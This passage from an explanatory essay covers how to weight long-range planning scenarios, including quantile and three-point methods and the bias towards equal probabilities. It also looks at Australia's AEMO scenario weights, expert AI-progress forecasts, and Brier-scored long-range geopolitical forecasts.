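Keynes allowed a way around this problem when each alternative contains a known number of equal, indivisible parts, because we can then count the parts. The regulator's probabilities of 10%, 25%, 45% and 20% correspond to 2, 5, 9 and 4 parts of 5% each. Equal weights on those twenty smaller scenarios would reproduce the original result, with generation first at $1.1m. But the company would already need the 45% estimate to know that nine of the twenty belong to the low-cost, high-demand future.

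The AER describes two ways to turn an uncertain quantity such as demand into scenarios. A company can choose equally spaced values and give the extreme ones less probability. Or it can rank the possible values, divide them into groups of equal probability such as quarters or tenths, pick a representative value from each group, and weight those values equally. With this quantile method, the chosen values are closer together near the middle, where demand is more likely to fall. The AER accepts either method, but a company's weights must be consistent with how it chose the scenarios.

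The next clause, which allows equal weights in the absence of evidence, fits awkwardly with that requirement. A company must already have a view of how likely each level of demand is before it can divide demand into four equally likely ranges, so quantile scenarios need just as much evidence as unequal weights do. Without that evidence, it can't tell whether its four scenarios are even roughly equally likely, but the clause allows it to proceed as if they were. That may be tolerable for a small project whose ranking barely changes with the weights, but it is much harder to defend when the weights decide the ranking.

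Splitting both capital costs and demand at their medians gives four futures with a probability of 25% each only if the two quantities are independent. If low costs tend to come with high demand, the company can split costs at the median first, then split demand at its median within each half. The line between low and high demand will then be higher in the low-cost half. Each future has a probability of 25% whatever the correlation, but the company has to recalculate every plan's benefits because "high demand" now refers to a different range in each half.

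Even correctly weighted quantile groups lose some of the uncertainty, because a single value represents each group. For example, a standard normal variable, which follows a bell curve with an average of zero, has a variance of 1. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the average. Dividing the variable into four equally likely groups, each represented by its average, lowers the variance to 0.86, while using ten groups lowers it to 0.96. The group average is usually a better representative than the group's middle value, which would lower the variance to 0.71 with four groups.

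### Low, middle and high cases

Many teams instead choose a low, a middle and a high case and give each a third of the weight. This combines values from one method with weights from another. If the low and high cases are the 5th and 95th percentiles, a third is too much weight for each, because demand has only a 5% chance of falling below the low case and a 5% chance of exceeding the high one.

For a standard normal variable, which has a variance of 1, equal weights on the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles give a variance that is 80% too high. Those percentiles are −1.645, 0 and +1.645, and 1.645 squared is 2.706, so the equally weighted variance is (2.706 + 0 + 2.706) / 3 = 1.80. Keefer and Bodily (1983) extended an earlier formula by the statisticians Pearson and Tukey into a three-point method that gives the same percentiles weights of 0.185, 0.63 and 0.185. The variance is then 2 × 0.185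 × 2.706 = 1.00.

Oil and gas companies tend to use the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. *Reexamining Discrete Approximations* (Hammond and Bickel, 2013) reports that some companies weight them 30%, 40% and 30%, while others use 25%, 50% and 25%, and that a company usually sticks to one rule.

| Percentiles | Weights | Variance (correct value 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| 5th, 50th, 95th | a third each | 1.80 |
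| 5th, 50th, 95th | 18.5%, 63%, 18.5% | 1.00 |
| 10th, 50th, 90th | a third each | 1.09 |
| 10th, 50th, 90th | 30%, 40%, 30% | 0.99 |
| 10th, 50th, 90th | 25%, 50%, 25% | 0.82 |

Equal weights do surprisingly well with the 10th and 90th percentiles, where they beat 25-50-25 weights. So a team that asks its experts for a "low case" without naming a percentile can't tell whether equal weights are nearly right or badly wrong.

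Too much variance doesn't affect the decision if a plan's benefit rises in a straight line with demand and demand follows a symmetrical distribution, because all five rows then give the same expected benefit. It matters when losses grow faster than the forecasting error. For example, if the damage from a power shortage or surplus rises with the square of the error, equal weights on the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles overstate the expected damage by 80%, which makes spare capacity look more valuable than it is.

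Equal weights get even the average wrong when a quantity is lopsided, as many construction costs are. Suppose a project has a median cost of $100m, a 5% chance of costing less than $44m and a 5% chance of costing more than $228m. If the logarithm of its cost follows a bell curve, the expected cost is $113m. Applying Keefer and Bodily's weights to these three costs also gives $113m, but equal weights give $124m. In the regulator's example, if each plan's three cost levels were weighted equally and the four futures kept their stated probabilities, generation's expected cost would fall from $27.4m to $26.3m. Its cost advantage over the demand-side option would grow from $0.3m to about $1.5m.

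### Checks to run before using equal weights

A planner can test a set of equal weights in an afternoon by merging scenarios, splitting them and redrawing the axes.

When two scenarios merge, the combined scenario should get the sum of their weights. The AER gives an example with five scenarios, one of which has a weight of 10% and matters only to projects in another region. If that scenario is a variant of the most likely one, which has a weight of 40%, the company can drop it and raise the most likely one to 50%. If all five scenarios had equal weights of 20%, the merged scenario should get 40%. A company that instead weighted the four remaining scenarios equally would give each 25%.

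In the four-future example, the company could keep the low-cost, high-demand future as one scenario and merge the other three into a second. Equal weights would then give the low-cost, high-demand future 50%, as they gave "red" for the unknown book. If the company averages the other three futures equally to get the merged scenario's benefits, generation ranks first, $0.5m ahead of the network option. The demand-side option, which ranked first with four scenarios, ranks last.

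The splitting check is quicker if the company finds the weight at which the best plan changes instead of inventing variants. If the other three futures share the remaining weight equally, the demand-side option is best while the low-cost, high-demand future has less than about 44%. Generation is best from there to about 54%, and the network option is best above that. Splitting any of the other three futures would not change the result, because the demand-side option is the best plan in each of them. Splitting all four futures in the same way would not change it either. If the company added high and low interest rates as a third factor, it would have eight scenarios of 12.5%, but each of the original futures would still total 25%.

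Redrawing the axes means describing the same uncertainty on another reasonable scale. Suppose capital costs could end up anywhere between 10% and 100% of today's level, and the company calls anything below 55% "low". The probability of low costs is 50% if all levels are equally likely, but 74% if equal ratios are equally likely, so that costs are as likely to end up between 20% and 40% as between 40% and 80%. With demand still at 50-50 and the plans' benefits unchanged, moving from the first scale to the second cuts the demand-side option's lead over generation from $4.25m to about $0.04m. If costs could fall to 5% of today's level, and the cutoff for "low" were again halfway along the range, the same change of scale would put generation ahead.

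The company could also define its futures by how many of the two factors turn out well: both, one or neither. Equal weights then give the low-cost, high-demand future a one-third probability, and the demand-side option still comes out well ahead. But they imply that high demand has a two-thirds chance if capital costs are low, a link between cost and demand that the team may not have considered.

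If the same plan is best after every reasonable change, the company can use equal weights without worrying much about whether they are right. In this example the best plan changes, and the splitting check shows that the company needs to find out whether the low-cost, high-demand future is more or less likely than about 44%.

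## Estimating unequal weights

The company in the regulator's example can estimate the chance that low capital costs will coincide with high demand by starting from smaller questions that people know something about, then revise the estimate as evidence arrives. The main hazard is that people asked to divide 100% among a list of futures tend to give probabilities that are closer to equal than what they believe.

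### From a base rate to a weight

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable past cases. In an invented example, a planner with three demand scenarios finds records for 20 similar grids, where demand grew slowly in 5, moderately in 11 and quickly in 4. Her starting weights are therefore 25%, 55% and 20%. Colleagues may object that some of the grids aren't comparable, or that 20 is a small sample. Both objections are useful because they are about checkable facts.

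People easily abandon base rates. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, told 603 Americans that a company would offer jobs to 10 of its 100 applicants, then showed them part of a recommendation letter for one applicant, K.T. It described her as cheerful, bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. The median estimate of her chances was 50% or 70%, depending on the wording of the question. To justify even 50%, such a letter would have to be nine times as common among successful applicants as among unsuccessful ones, which is hard to believe of a letter this lukewarm. A planner can guard against the same mistake by writing down the base rate first, then giving a reason and a size for each adjustment.

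The next step is to break each scenario into questions that somebody can answer. The regulator's 45% for low costs with high demand is the product of a 65% chance that capital costs turn out low and a 69% chance that demand is high if they do. Engineers who build power stations may be able to estimate the first number but not the second. Asking for the two separately also makes people think about the link between cost and demand, which they can easily overlook when they judge a whole scenario.

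People should then write down their own probabilities before they hear anyone else's, so that the most senior person doesn't set the answer for everyone. Afterwards, they can discuss their estimates and revise them.

The simplest way to combine the answers is to average them. Suppose three experts give three scenarios probabilities of 60/30/10, 50/20/30 and 20/70/10. The averages are 43%, 40% and 17%. The medians are 50%, 30% and 10%, which add up to only 90%, so the planner would have to rescale them. Either way, she should keep the individual answers, because the second scenario's average of 40% could have come from three experts who all said 40%, when in fact they said 30%, 20% and 70%.

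Averaging can also be too cautious. Suppose two experts both start at 50%, and each then finds separate evidence that doubles the odds of a scenario. Each now estimates 67%, so their average is also 67%. But someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by four and estimate 80%. The planner can only make this correction if she knows how much the experts' evidence overlaps, which is another reason to collect their reasoning along with their estimates.

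### Updating after an early sign

Suppose a planner begins with the weights that AEMO published for its 2026 plan: 27% for Slower Growth, 46% for Step Change and 27% for Accelerated Transition. She picks an early sign to watch, such as whether data centres apply for more than a certain amount of grid capacity by 2028. Then she estimates how likely that is in each scenario. The estimates used below, 20%, 50% and 70%, are invented.

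| Scenario | Starting weight | Chance of the sign | Weight if it appears | Weight if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower Growth | 27% | 20% | 11% | 41% |
| Step Change | 46% | 50% | 49% | 44% |
| Accelerated Transition | 27% | 70% | 40% | 15% |

She calculates the fourth column by multiplying each scenario's starting weight by the chance of seeing the sign in that scenario, which gives 5.4%, 23% and 18.9%. These add up to 47.3%, the overall chance of seeing the sign. She then divides each product by that total to get the new weights. She calculates the last column the same way, using the chances of *not* seeing the sign.

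The sign changes the weights of the two outer scenarios a lot but barely changes the weight of Step Change, because its 50% probability under that scenario is close to its overall probability of 47.3%. If the sign were equally likely in all three scenarios, no weight would change, however dramatic the news. Data centres would also cause some of any fast growth in electricity sales, so if she treated that growth as a second, independent sign, she would count part of the same evidence twice.

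People don't naturally update like this. In the experiments in *Partition-Edit-Count* (Fox and Levav, 2004), participants tended to list the possibilities, cross out those the new information excluded and count the rest. If news ruled out Slower Growth, a planner who did this would give the two remaining scenarios 50% each. The correct update keeps their ratio of 46 to 27, so Step Change gets 63% and Accelerated Transition 37%.

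### Short-range questions for long-range scenarios

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) proposed a systematic way to find such signs. Planners would first write scenarios that imagine the distant future, then derive from each one a cluster of short-range questions whose answers would show which way the world was heading. Forecasters would put probabilities on those questions, as they do in the forecasting tournaments that Tetlock, a psychologist, is known for running. Tournament questions resolve within months or a few years, so researchers can score the forecasts.

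The forecasts can be useful even before the questions resolve. The weights in the table imply a 47% chance that the sign will appear. If a group of forecasters with a good record says 80%, their forecast is inconsistent with the planner's weights. If she trusts the forecast, she can mix the table's last two columns 80 to 20, which gives 17% for Slower Growth, 48% for Step Change and 35% for Accelerated Transition.

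Trials of the idea have been less conclusive than the arithmetic. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology tried a version on its forecasting platform, Foretell. Such a trial can show that a crowd will regularly forecast such questions, but it can't show whether the questions point to the right long-run scenario until the outcome is known.

Another attempt suggests that good questions are hard to find. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together people who were worried about an AI catastrophe this century and people who thought it very unlikely. The two groups looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would bring their views closer, but even the best ones would have closed only a small part of the gap. The participants disagreed mostly about what would happen later, and short-range questions can do little to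 resolve that disagreement.

### How strongly a list affects the answers

Equal weights depend entirely on how someone divides the future into scenarios, as the examples of the cube factory and the unknown book showed. Estimating the weights only partly solves this problem.

The standard demonstration is *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Fox and Rottenstreich, 2003). Fox and Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week. That wording suggests two possibilities, Sunday is hotter or it isn't, and so a default of 1/2. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities and a default of 1/7. Both questions describe the same event, but answers leaned towards the default each wording suggested.

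Those studies were small. Ding and Feldman repeated four of them in one online experiment after publicly registering their plan. They gave 300 people the two-way wordings and 303 people the many-way wordings. The effect sizes below are the differences between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations, except in the last row, which uses a similar measure for percentages.

| Question | People in 2003 | Effect in 2003 | Answers in 2025 (two-way / many-way) | Effect in 2025 |
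|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 94 | 0.55 (three questions pooled) | 24% / 15% | 0.25 |
| A named team wins its league | same 94 | pooled | 20% / 15% | 0.15 |
| A named stock rises the most | same 94 | pooled | 10% / 5% | 0.08 |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 42 | 0.87 | 60% / 71% | 0.48 |
| K.T. gets a job offer | 73 | 0.47 | 70% / 50% | 0.40 |
| Bets on the stock instead of taking $10 | 144 | 0.32 | 21% / 24% | 0.08, wrong direction |

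The answers in 2025 are medians, except in the last row, which shows the share of people who took the bet. The weekday question tests whether the many-way wording simply makes people give lower numbers. Its many-way default is 5/7, or 71%, which is higher than 1/2. Answers rose with that wording, and the median was exactly 71%.

The effect held up for the weather and the job offer, only weakly for the team, and not at all for the stock or the bet. Ding and Feldman call this a mostly successful replication, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a database of replications, records it as mixed. The disagreement is partly about how to count the results. Ding and Feldman had said in advance that they would declare success if three of the four studies worked, but not how they would count the first study if only some of its three questions did. After seeing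 the data, they decided to count it as a success.

"Smaller than first reported, and not universal" seems a fair description. Question order may explain the failure of the stock question, since people who happened to answer it first did show a difference (averages of 22% and 14%), though only one of two statistical tests passed the strict threshold that Ding and Feldman had set. The failed bet is a bigger problem for planners, because it was the only item that asked people for a choice instead of a number. But they weren't betting real money, unlike some of the participants in 2003, and a planner who multiplies benefits by stated weights is using the numbers anyway.

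The most relevant paper on weights is *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005). Decision analysts often give an expert a ready-made partition and ask for the probability of each part, which is also how most people would ask for scenario weights. In five studies, Fox and Clemen found that answers leaned towards equal probabilities for each part of the partition used, both for separate events and for ranges of a continuous quantity. The bias was smaller when people knew more about the subject, but it persisted even among top experts in decision analysis.

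### Why people drift towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen explain the bias by anchoring and adjustment. People start by giving everything on the list an equal probability, then adjust toward what they believe, but stop too soon. This accounts for the smaller bias among people who know more, since they have more reasons to keep adjusting. Fox and Clemen concluded that rival explanations couldn't fully account for the results: that listing an event brings it to mind, that people are unsure what vague categories include, or that they guess what the questioner wants.

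Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, offers a more mathematical account. In his model a person has underlying beliefs p but reports different probabilities r. She wants r to be close to p, and she also wants to stay noncommittal, meaning that she prefers reports with high entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. She chooses r to minimise

λ × (distance of r from p) − (1 − λ) × (entropy of r),

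where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of rᵢ ln(rᵢ/pᵢ), and λ sets the balance between her two aims. The solution for K scenarios is

rᵢ = pᵢ^λ / (p₁^λ + p₂^λ + … + p_K^λ).

She reports exactly what she believes when λ = 1 and gives every scenario a probability of 1/K when λ = 0. Values in between lower the large probabilities and raise the small ones.

Suleymanov fitted the model to an experiment in which Benjamin and colleagues asked people how many heads would come up in ten tosses of a fair coin. The best-fitting single value of λ was about 0.69 for 308 Berkeley students and about 0.23 for 104 customers at a food court in Pittsburgh. The customers came much closer than the students to giving equal shares.

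A pull of this size could change the decision in the regulator's example. Suppose the company's experts believe the stated probabilities of 10%, 25%, 45% and 20%, but report them with the students' λ of 0.69. Their answers would be 14%, 26%, 39% and 22%. The demand-side option would then rank first at $1.1m and generation would drop to roughly zero, even though generation is the better choice on the experts' own beliefs. A λ of 0.93 is enough to reverse the ranking, and it lowers the 45% only to about 43.5%, a distortion no planner would notice from the answers alone.

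A single λ doesn't describe people very well, though. When the students had three groups of outcomes (0 to 4 heads, exactly 5, and 6 to 10), they gave each a probability of almost exactly a third. The true probabilities are 38%, 25% and 38%, and the best-fitting λ is 0.05. When they had five groups, with 4, 5 and 6 heads listed separately, the best-fitting λ was 2.17. This means they overstated the differences, apparently because they were sure that five heads was by far the most likely result. Suleymanov therefore lets λ vary with the list, arguing that people are more confident about some divisions than others. That fits the data far better, but it makes the model less useful to a planner, who doesn't know in advance which λ her list will produce.

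The fitted formula can't distinguish people who fail to adjust from people who prefer not to commit. Suleymanov shows that wanting high entropy is mathematically the same as wanting to stay close to equal probabilities, so both explanations predict the same reports. But they suggest different remedies. A person who adjusts too little needs more evidence or more time, while someone who dislikes committing may need anonymity or a reward for accuracy.

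### Asking in more than one way

The most promising remedy is to ask about the same futures under several divisions and compare the answers. In Suleymanov's version, an expert judges each scenario separately, against everything else. Suppose the expert gives three scenarios 57%, 32% and 23%. These should total 100% but total 112%, and the excess shows how strong the pull is. If λ is the same for all three questions, the underlying beliefs sum to 100% only when λ is about 0.69, which gives beliefs of 60%, 25% and 15%. Scaling the answers down to total 100% would give 51%, 29% and 21%, which keeps most of the distortion.

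You can undo the pull by hand by turning each answer into odds and raising the odds to the power 1/λ. For the first scenario, 57% is odds of 1.33 to 1. Raising those odds to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

Suleymanov tested the method on the coin tosses, where the true probabilities are known. The recovered beliefs were close to those probabilities, except that they overstated the chances of exactly five heads and of extreme results, two errors that earlier research had also found. Using these beliefs also improved the model's predictions for the three other divisions, cutting the typical error for the full list of eleven outcomes from 3.1 percentage points to 1.4. This is encouraging, but the test used group averages from one data set about coins, so the method may not work as well for one engineer thinking about 2050.

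*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008) proposes another method. It models each reported probability as a mixture of the person's belief and an equal share, so the pull towards equal weights is a fixed amount. Suppose a planner asks separately how likely demand growth is to stay below 1%, below 2% and below 3%. Each is a yes-or-no question, so each answer contains the same fixed pull towards 50%, which cancels when she subtracts one answer from the next. If the answers are 30%, 50% and 65%, the differences are 20 and 15 points, which makes growth of 1% to 2% about a third more likely than growth of 2% to 3%. She needs to ask further questions to estimate the probabilities of growth below 1% and above 3%. The paper's experiments support both the model and the method.

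Some obvious fixes work less well. Letting people give a range instead of a single probability doesn't remove the bias. In the two studies of *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, ordinary people's lower and upper bounds also depended on how the possibilities were divided. Stating a base rate isn't enough either, as K.T.'s case showed. Choosing people who know the subject reduces the bias, but Suleymanov lists studies that found it in professional forecasters, lawyers, doctors, car mechanics and options traders. The traders made consistent choices when they knew the odds, but became partition dependent when they had to judge the odds themselves.

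A team that can't do any modelling can still split its experts into two groups and give them different lists of scenarios. One group might judge three scenarios, while the other judges the same three with Step Change divided in two. If the second group's total for the two halves is much higher than the first group's figure for the whole, the choice of list is affecting the estimates. The size of the gap gives a rough idea of how far to trust either figure, though it doesn't show what the correct weight is.

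### Australia's three sets of weights

AEMO has weighted its scenarios with outside help for several consecutive plans. For the 2022 plan, its expert panel gave 50% to Step Change, 29% to Progressive Change, 17% to Hydrogen Superpower and 4% to Slow Change.

For the next national plan, officially called the Integrated System Plan (ISP), AEMO held a Delphi panel, in which people vote anonymously over several rounds and can revise their votes after reading each other's reasons. According to AEMO's *2024 ISP Delphi Panel* (2023), 33 people took part on 1 September 2023, from consumer groups, network companies, generators, retailers, universities, industry associations and government. They judged whole scenarios directly, giving 43% to Step Change, 42% to Progressive Change, and 15% to Green Energy Exports, a future with very fast emissions cuts and a large export industry.

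*ISP Consumer Panel in their own words* (Henley, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) reports that AEMO had discussed with the panel whether the Delphi method could be improved. For the 2026 plan, AEMO asked the 25 people at its September 2025 workshop to judge 18 parameters instead of whole scenarios. It then weighted their votes by importance to get scenario weights of 46%, 27% and 27%.

| Plan | Weights | Points to move to make the weights equal |
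|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 50, 29, 17, 4 | 29 |
| 2024 | 43, 42, 15 | 18 |
| 2026 | 46, 27, 27 | 13 |

The weights have moved steadily closer to equal. They matter because AEMO's *ISP Methodology* (2025) uses weighted net benefits and a rule based on weighted regrets to rank plans. The $28 billion net benefit of the new transmission lines in AEMO's *2026 Integrated System Plan* (2026) is also a weighted average across the three scenarios.

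### Evidence or bias

The change in the scenario itself is a good explanation for part of the shift. Of the 33 members of the 2024 panel, 18 had put Green Energy Exports below 15%. AEMO then replaced it with a scenario focused on the domestic market, now called Accelerated Transition, to better match the industry's likely development. A moderate scenario should get more weight than the extreme one it replaces, so 27% may be the right weight for the new one.

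The symmetry could also come from the design. AEMO's scenarios now run from slow to fast, with Step Change in the middle, and anyone who builds a low and a high case at similar distances from the centre should expect roughly symmetric weights. AEMO's weights fall between the two sets of weights that oil and gas companies use for low, middle and high cases.

The 2024 votes left one scenario at 15%, which also counts against a strong pull towards a third each. But the result depended on who was on the panel. Consumer advocates and academics thought Progressive Change more likely, while every other group favoured Step Change. Consumer advocates made up 31% of the voting panel, which AEMO had designed with its consumer panel. The two scenarios were one point apart, so inviting a few different people could have changed which one was "most likely", and a plan must have a positive net benefit in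 that scenario to be selected. Panel members also disagreed a good deal about Progressive Change, which its average doesn't show. Six people put it below 15%, while only two put Step Change that low.

The 2026 method has more points at which panellists can drift towards equal shares, because they vote on each parameter, and any drift carries through to the total. The 18 sets of votes must also be turned into three weights, and the result depends on how the parameters are related. Suppose the panel gave every parameter the same answer, with 46% for its Step Change setting and 27% for each of the others. If all the parameters always moved together, Step Change would have a probability of 46%. If they were independent, the chance of all 18 matching Step Change would be about one in a million, which is still nearly 15,000 times the chance of all 18 matching Slower Growth. The same votes could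 therefore support mild or overwhelming odds in favour of Step Change over Slower Growth. A weighted average of the votes would give 46% in both cases, but it would measure how well the scenarios match the panel's expectations on average, not the probability that one of them happens.

The links between parameters aren't obvious either. Henley and colleagues told AEMO that slower economic growth might lead households to buy *more* solar panels and batteries, to cut their bills. Somebody has to judge these links before converting the votes into probabilities.

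To correct the published weights with Suleymanov's formula, a planner would need a λ measured on the same people with the same kind of question, which would mean asking them under more than one division. Without that measurement, the possible corrections are too far apart to be useful. If the panel had reported whole scenarios with a λ of 0.69, the underlying belief in Step Change would be 52%. With the food court's 0.23 it would be 84%, and with the 2.17 from the five-group question it would be 39%.

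The bias towards equal shares may have contributed to the published figures, but a more moderate fast scenario and a symmetrical design could produce them without it. The 46% is best read as informed opinion, with a plausible range that includes both 39% and 52%.

The AER's review of AEMO's draft 2026 plan asked for better explanations of several things, such as a lower forecast for home and business batteries, but not of the weights. The review only covers whether AEMO has explained its inputs, and explicitly leaves out whether its decisions were right, so it doesn't show whether the weights are sound.

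### What the 46% leaves out

All three of AEMO's scenarios assume that governments' energy and emissions policies are met, so the 46% is conditional on that. The Centre for Independent Studies, a think tank, asked for a rule requiring a scenario without the state and territory targets. The Australian Energy Market Commission, which sets the electricity rules, refused in *Treatment of policies and costs in the ISP* (2026). AEMO does test a future in which construction runs late and some 2030 targets slip, and finds that its chosen plan holds up. But that future has no weight in the average, so its probability does not affect the $28 billion.

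The forecast for batteries illustrates how a planner might handle news that arrives after the weights are set. In its draft plan of December 2025, AEMO forecast 27 GW of household and business batteries by 2050 under Step Change. In the final plan six months later, it raised the forecast to 35 GW, largely because a federal subsidy had proved popular. The subsidy exists in every scenario, so a rush to buy batteries may be almost as likely under Slower Growth as under Accelerated Transition. If so, AEMO was right to change the forecast, but the weights should barely change.

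The next plan may provide a real test of partition dependence. In a later update, Henley and colleagues (2026) suggested adding a fourth scenario for 2028 built around distributed energy, meaning power that homes, businesses and communities produce and store themselves. Suppose that future is half of what people now count as Step Change. Splitting it off should leave the combined weight of the two at 46%. If the panel instead judges four whole scenarios with a λ of 0.69, their combined weight will rise to about 51% without any new information. AEMO could measure this effect directly by giving half of the panel the old list of scenarios.

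### Expert weights for AI scenarios

AI forecasters face the same problem with a much thinner record to draw on. The OECD gave no probabilities for its four AI scenarios, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, has collected something close to them. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys the same computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the industry. The first results, from 2025, cover three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a helpful assistant but does not transform society, and in the rapid one it outperforms the best human software engineers and speeds up research enormously. The average expert put 28% on slow progress and 23% on rapid, leaving about half for the moderate scenario.

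Those numbers are close to AEMO's, with roughly half the weight in the middle and a quarter on each side. Both sets could be reasonable judgements, or people might give similar weights to any list of slow, medium and fast scenarios. Asking some of the panel only how likely rapid progress is, against everything else, would help to show which explanation is right.

The survey's wording also makes its answers hard to use as probabilities. It asked what share of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still answer 23% for rapid, because she expects about a quarter of her colleagues to choose it. Her answer works as a probability only if she expects the panel to be nearly unanimous. The 23% also dates from 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. A planner would do better to treat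 it as a starting weight, and multiply each scenario's weight by how likely that progress was under that scenario.

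## Judging how far ahead forecasts can be trusted

A planner who has estimated unequal weights, for AI or for an electricity grid, still has to decide how much to rely on them. Past forecasts offer some guidance, although few people have put probabilities on events ten or more years away and scored them later. In the records that exist, accuracy depends at least as much on the subject as on how far ahead the forecast looks. Nuclear specialists did well at judging, 25 years ahead, which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, while some of the world's best forecasters did badly on AI progress about three years ahead.

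### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (f − x)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Researchers average the scores over many forecasts, and lower is better.

The average splits into three parts:

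average Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

To calculate calibration error and resolution, you group the forecasts by the probability given, with all the 10% forecasts in one group, all the 20% forecasts in another, and so on. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's probability and how often its events happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between how often each group's events happened and the base rate, so it measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. Larger groups count for more in both averages. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, and it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

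Suppose four people forecast 100 events, of which 20 happen. Two of the forecasters sort the events into the same two groups: 80 unlikely ones, of which 8 happen, and 20 likely ones, of which 12 happen.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Uncertainty | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for the unlikely group, 60% for the likely one | 0 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 0% for the unlikely group, 80% for the likely one | 0.016 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.136 |
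| 20% for everything | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 50% for everything | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.25 |

The second person sorts the events as well as the first but exaggerates how much they differ in likelihood. The third is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, like Dawid's weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day.

A forecaster who always says 50% weights yes and no equally and gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. Always saying 0% gives a score equal to the base rate, so it beats 50% whenever fewer than a quarter of the events happen. Always quoting the correct base rate does slightly better still. Neither method requires any knowledge of the individual cases, so beating 50% on rare events is very weak evidence of expertise.

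### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a region would secede or a border would change.

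The researchers counted people as experts if they had worked or published on the subject. By that standard, there were four nuclear experts in 1988, and eleven nuclear experts and nine border experts in 1997. The others were highly educated generalists.

Three countries changed their nuclear status: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change, including Sudan's split and Russia's seizure of Ukrainian territory. The table gives the average Brier scores next to those of two simple rules.

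| Subject and horizon | Share that happened | Always "no change" | Always the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
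| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across all horizons, nuclear experts averaged 0.034 and non-experts 0.057. On borders, experts averaged 0.097 and non-experts 0.092, a difference too small to be meaningful.

Everyone easily beat the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored, but the design almost guaranteed this. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects in which less than 25% of cases changed over 25 years, so even always predicting "no change" would have beaten 50%. The base-rate rule is much harder to beat because it uses the true frequency for each period, which nobody could have known in advance.

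The nuclear experts cut that rule's error by about two-thirds at ten years and by half at 25. At five years they only matched the rule, which had hardly any error to cut because Pakistan's tests were the only change in 42 questions. On borders, both experts and non-experts cut the error by about a third at five and ten years, but by only a little over a tenth at 25.

Scores get worse at longer horizons partly because the questions get harder. More borders have time to change, so the uncertainty term rises from 0.09 at five years to 0.17 at 25, and the score of a forecaster who quoted the exact base rate would worsen by the same amount. It is fairer to compare how much the forecasters beat the base rate by at each horizon. On borders, their lead was 0.03, 0.04 and 0.02 at the three horizons, and for nuclear experts it was zero, 0.06 and 0.05. Neither lead falls steadily, so this study doesn't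 support a general cutoff after which forecasts become worthless.

### What the experts were good at

The nuclear experts' advantage came almost entirely from resolution, which was 0.046 for them and 0.023 for non-experts. Calibration error was tiny for both groups. For countries that went nuclear within 25 years, experts gave an average probability of 72% and non-experts 52%. For countries that didn't, experts averaged 9% and non-experts 13%.

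The nuclear experts raised fewer false alarms than the generalists, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers they study. When the experts gave an event a probability above 50%, it happened 77% of the time, compared with 55% for non-experts.

The experts' reasoning may have been fairly simple. One wrote in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but powerful forces deterred them, and named South Asia and North Korea as the places to worry about. The researchers suggest that a few questions might reproduce most of the experts' forecasts: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is threatened, and whether allies or sanctions could dissuade it. No comparable questions seem to have helped with forecasts about borders. The engineering needed for a bomb is well understood, while theories of why states break up are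 much less settled.

Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy, and it helped most for forecasts 25 years ahead. At that range, a plain average did slightly better than a more sophisticated method for combining people's separate information. One likely explanation is that most disagreement at that range was noise, which averaging cancels out.

People were less good at extending a short-range probability to a longer period. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, and the periods are independent, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most forecasters whose short-range probability was 10% or more raised their answers by less than this formula implies. The formula assumes a constant risk, but a planner can use it to check whether a panel's five-year and 25-year answers are consistent.

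### How far the 25-year study can be trusted

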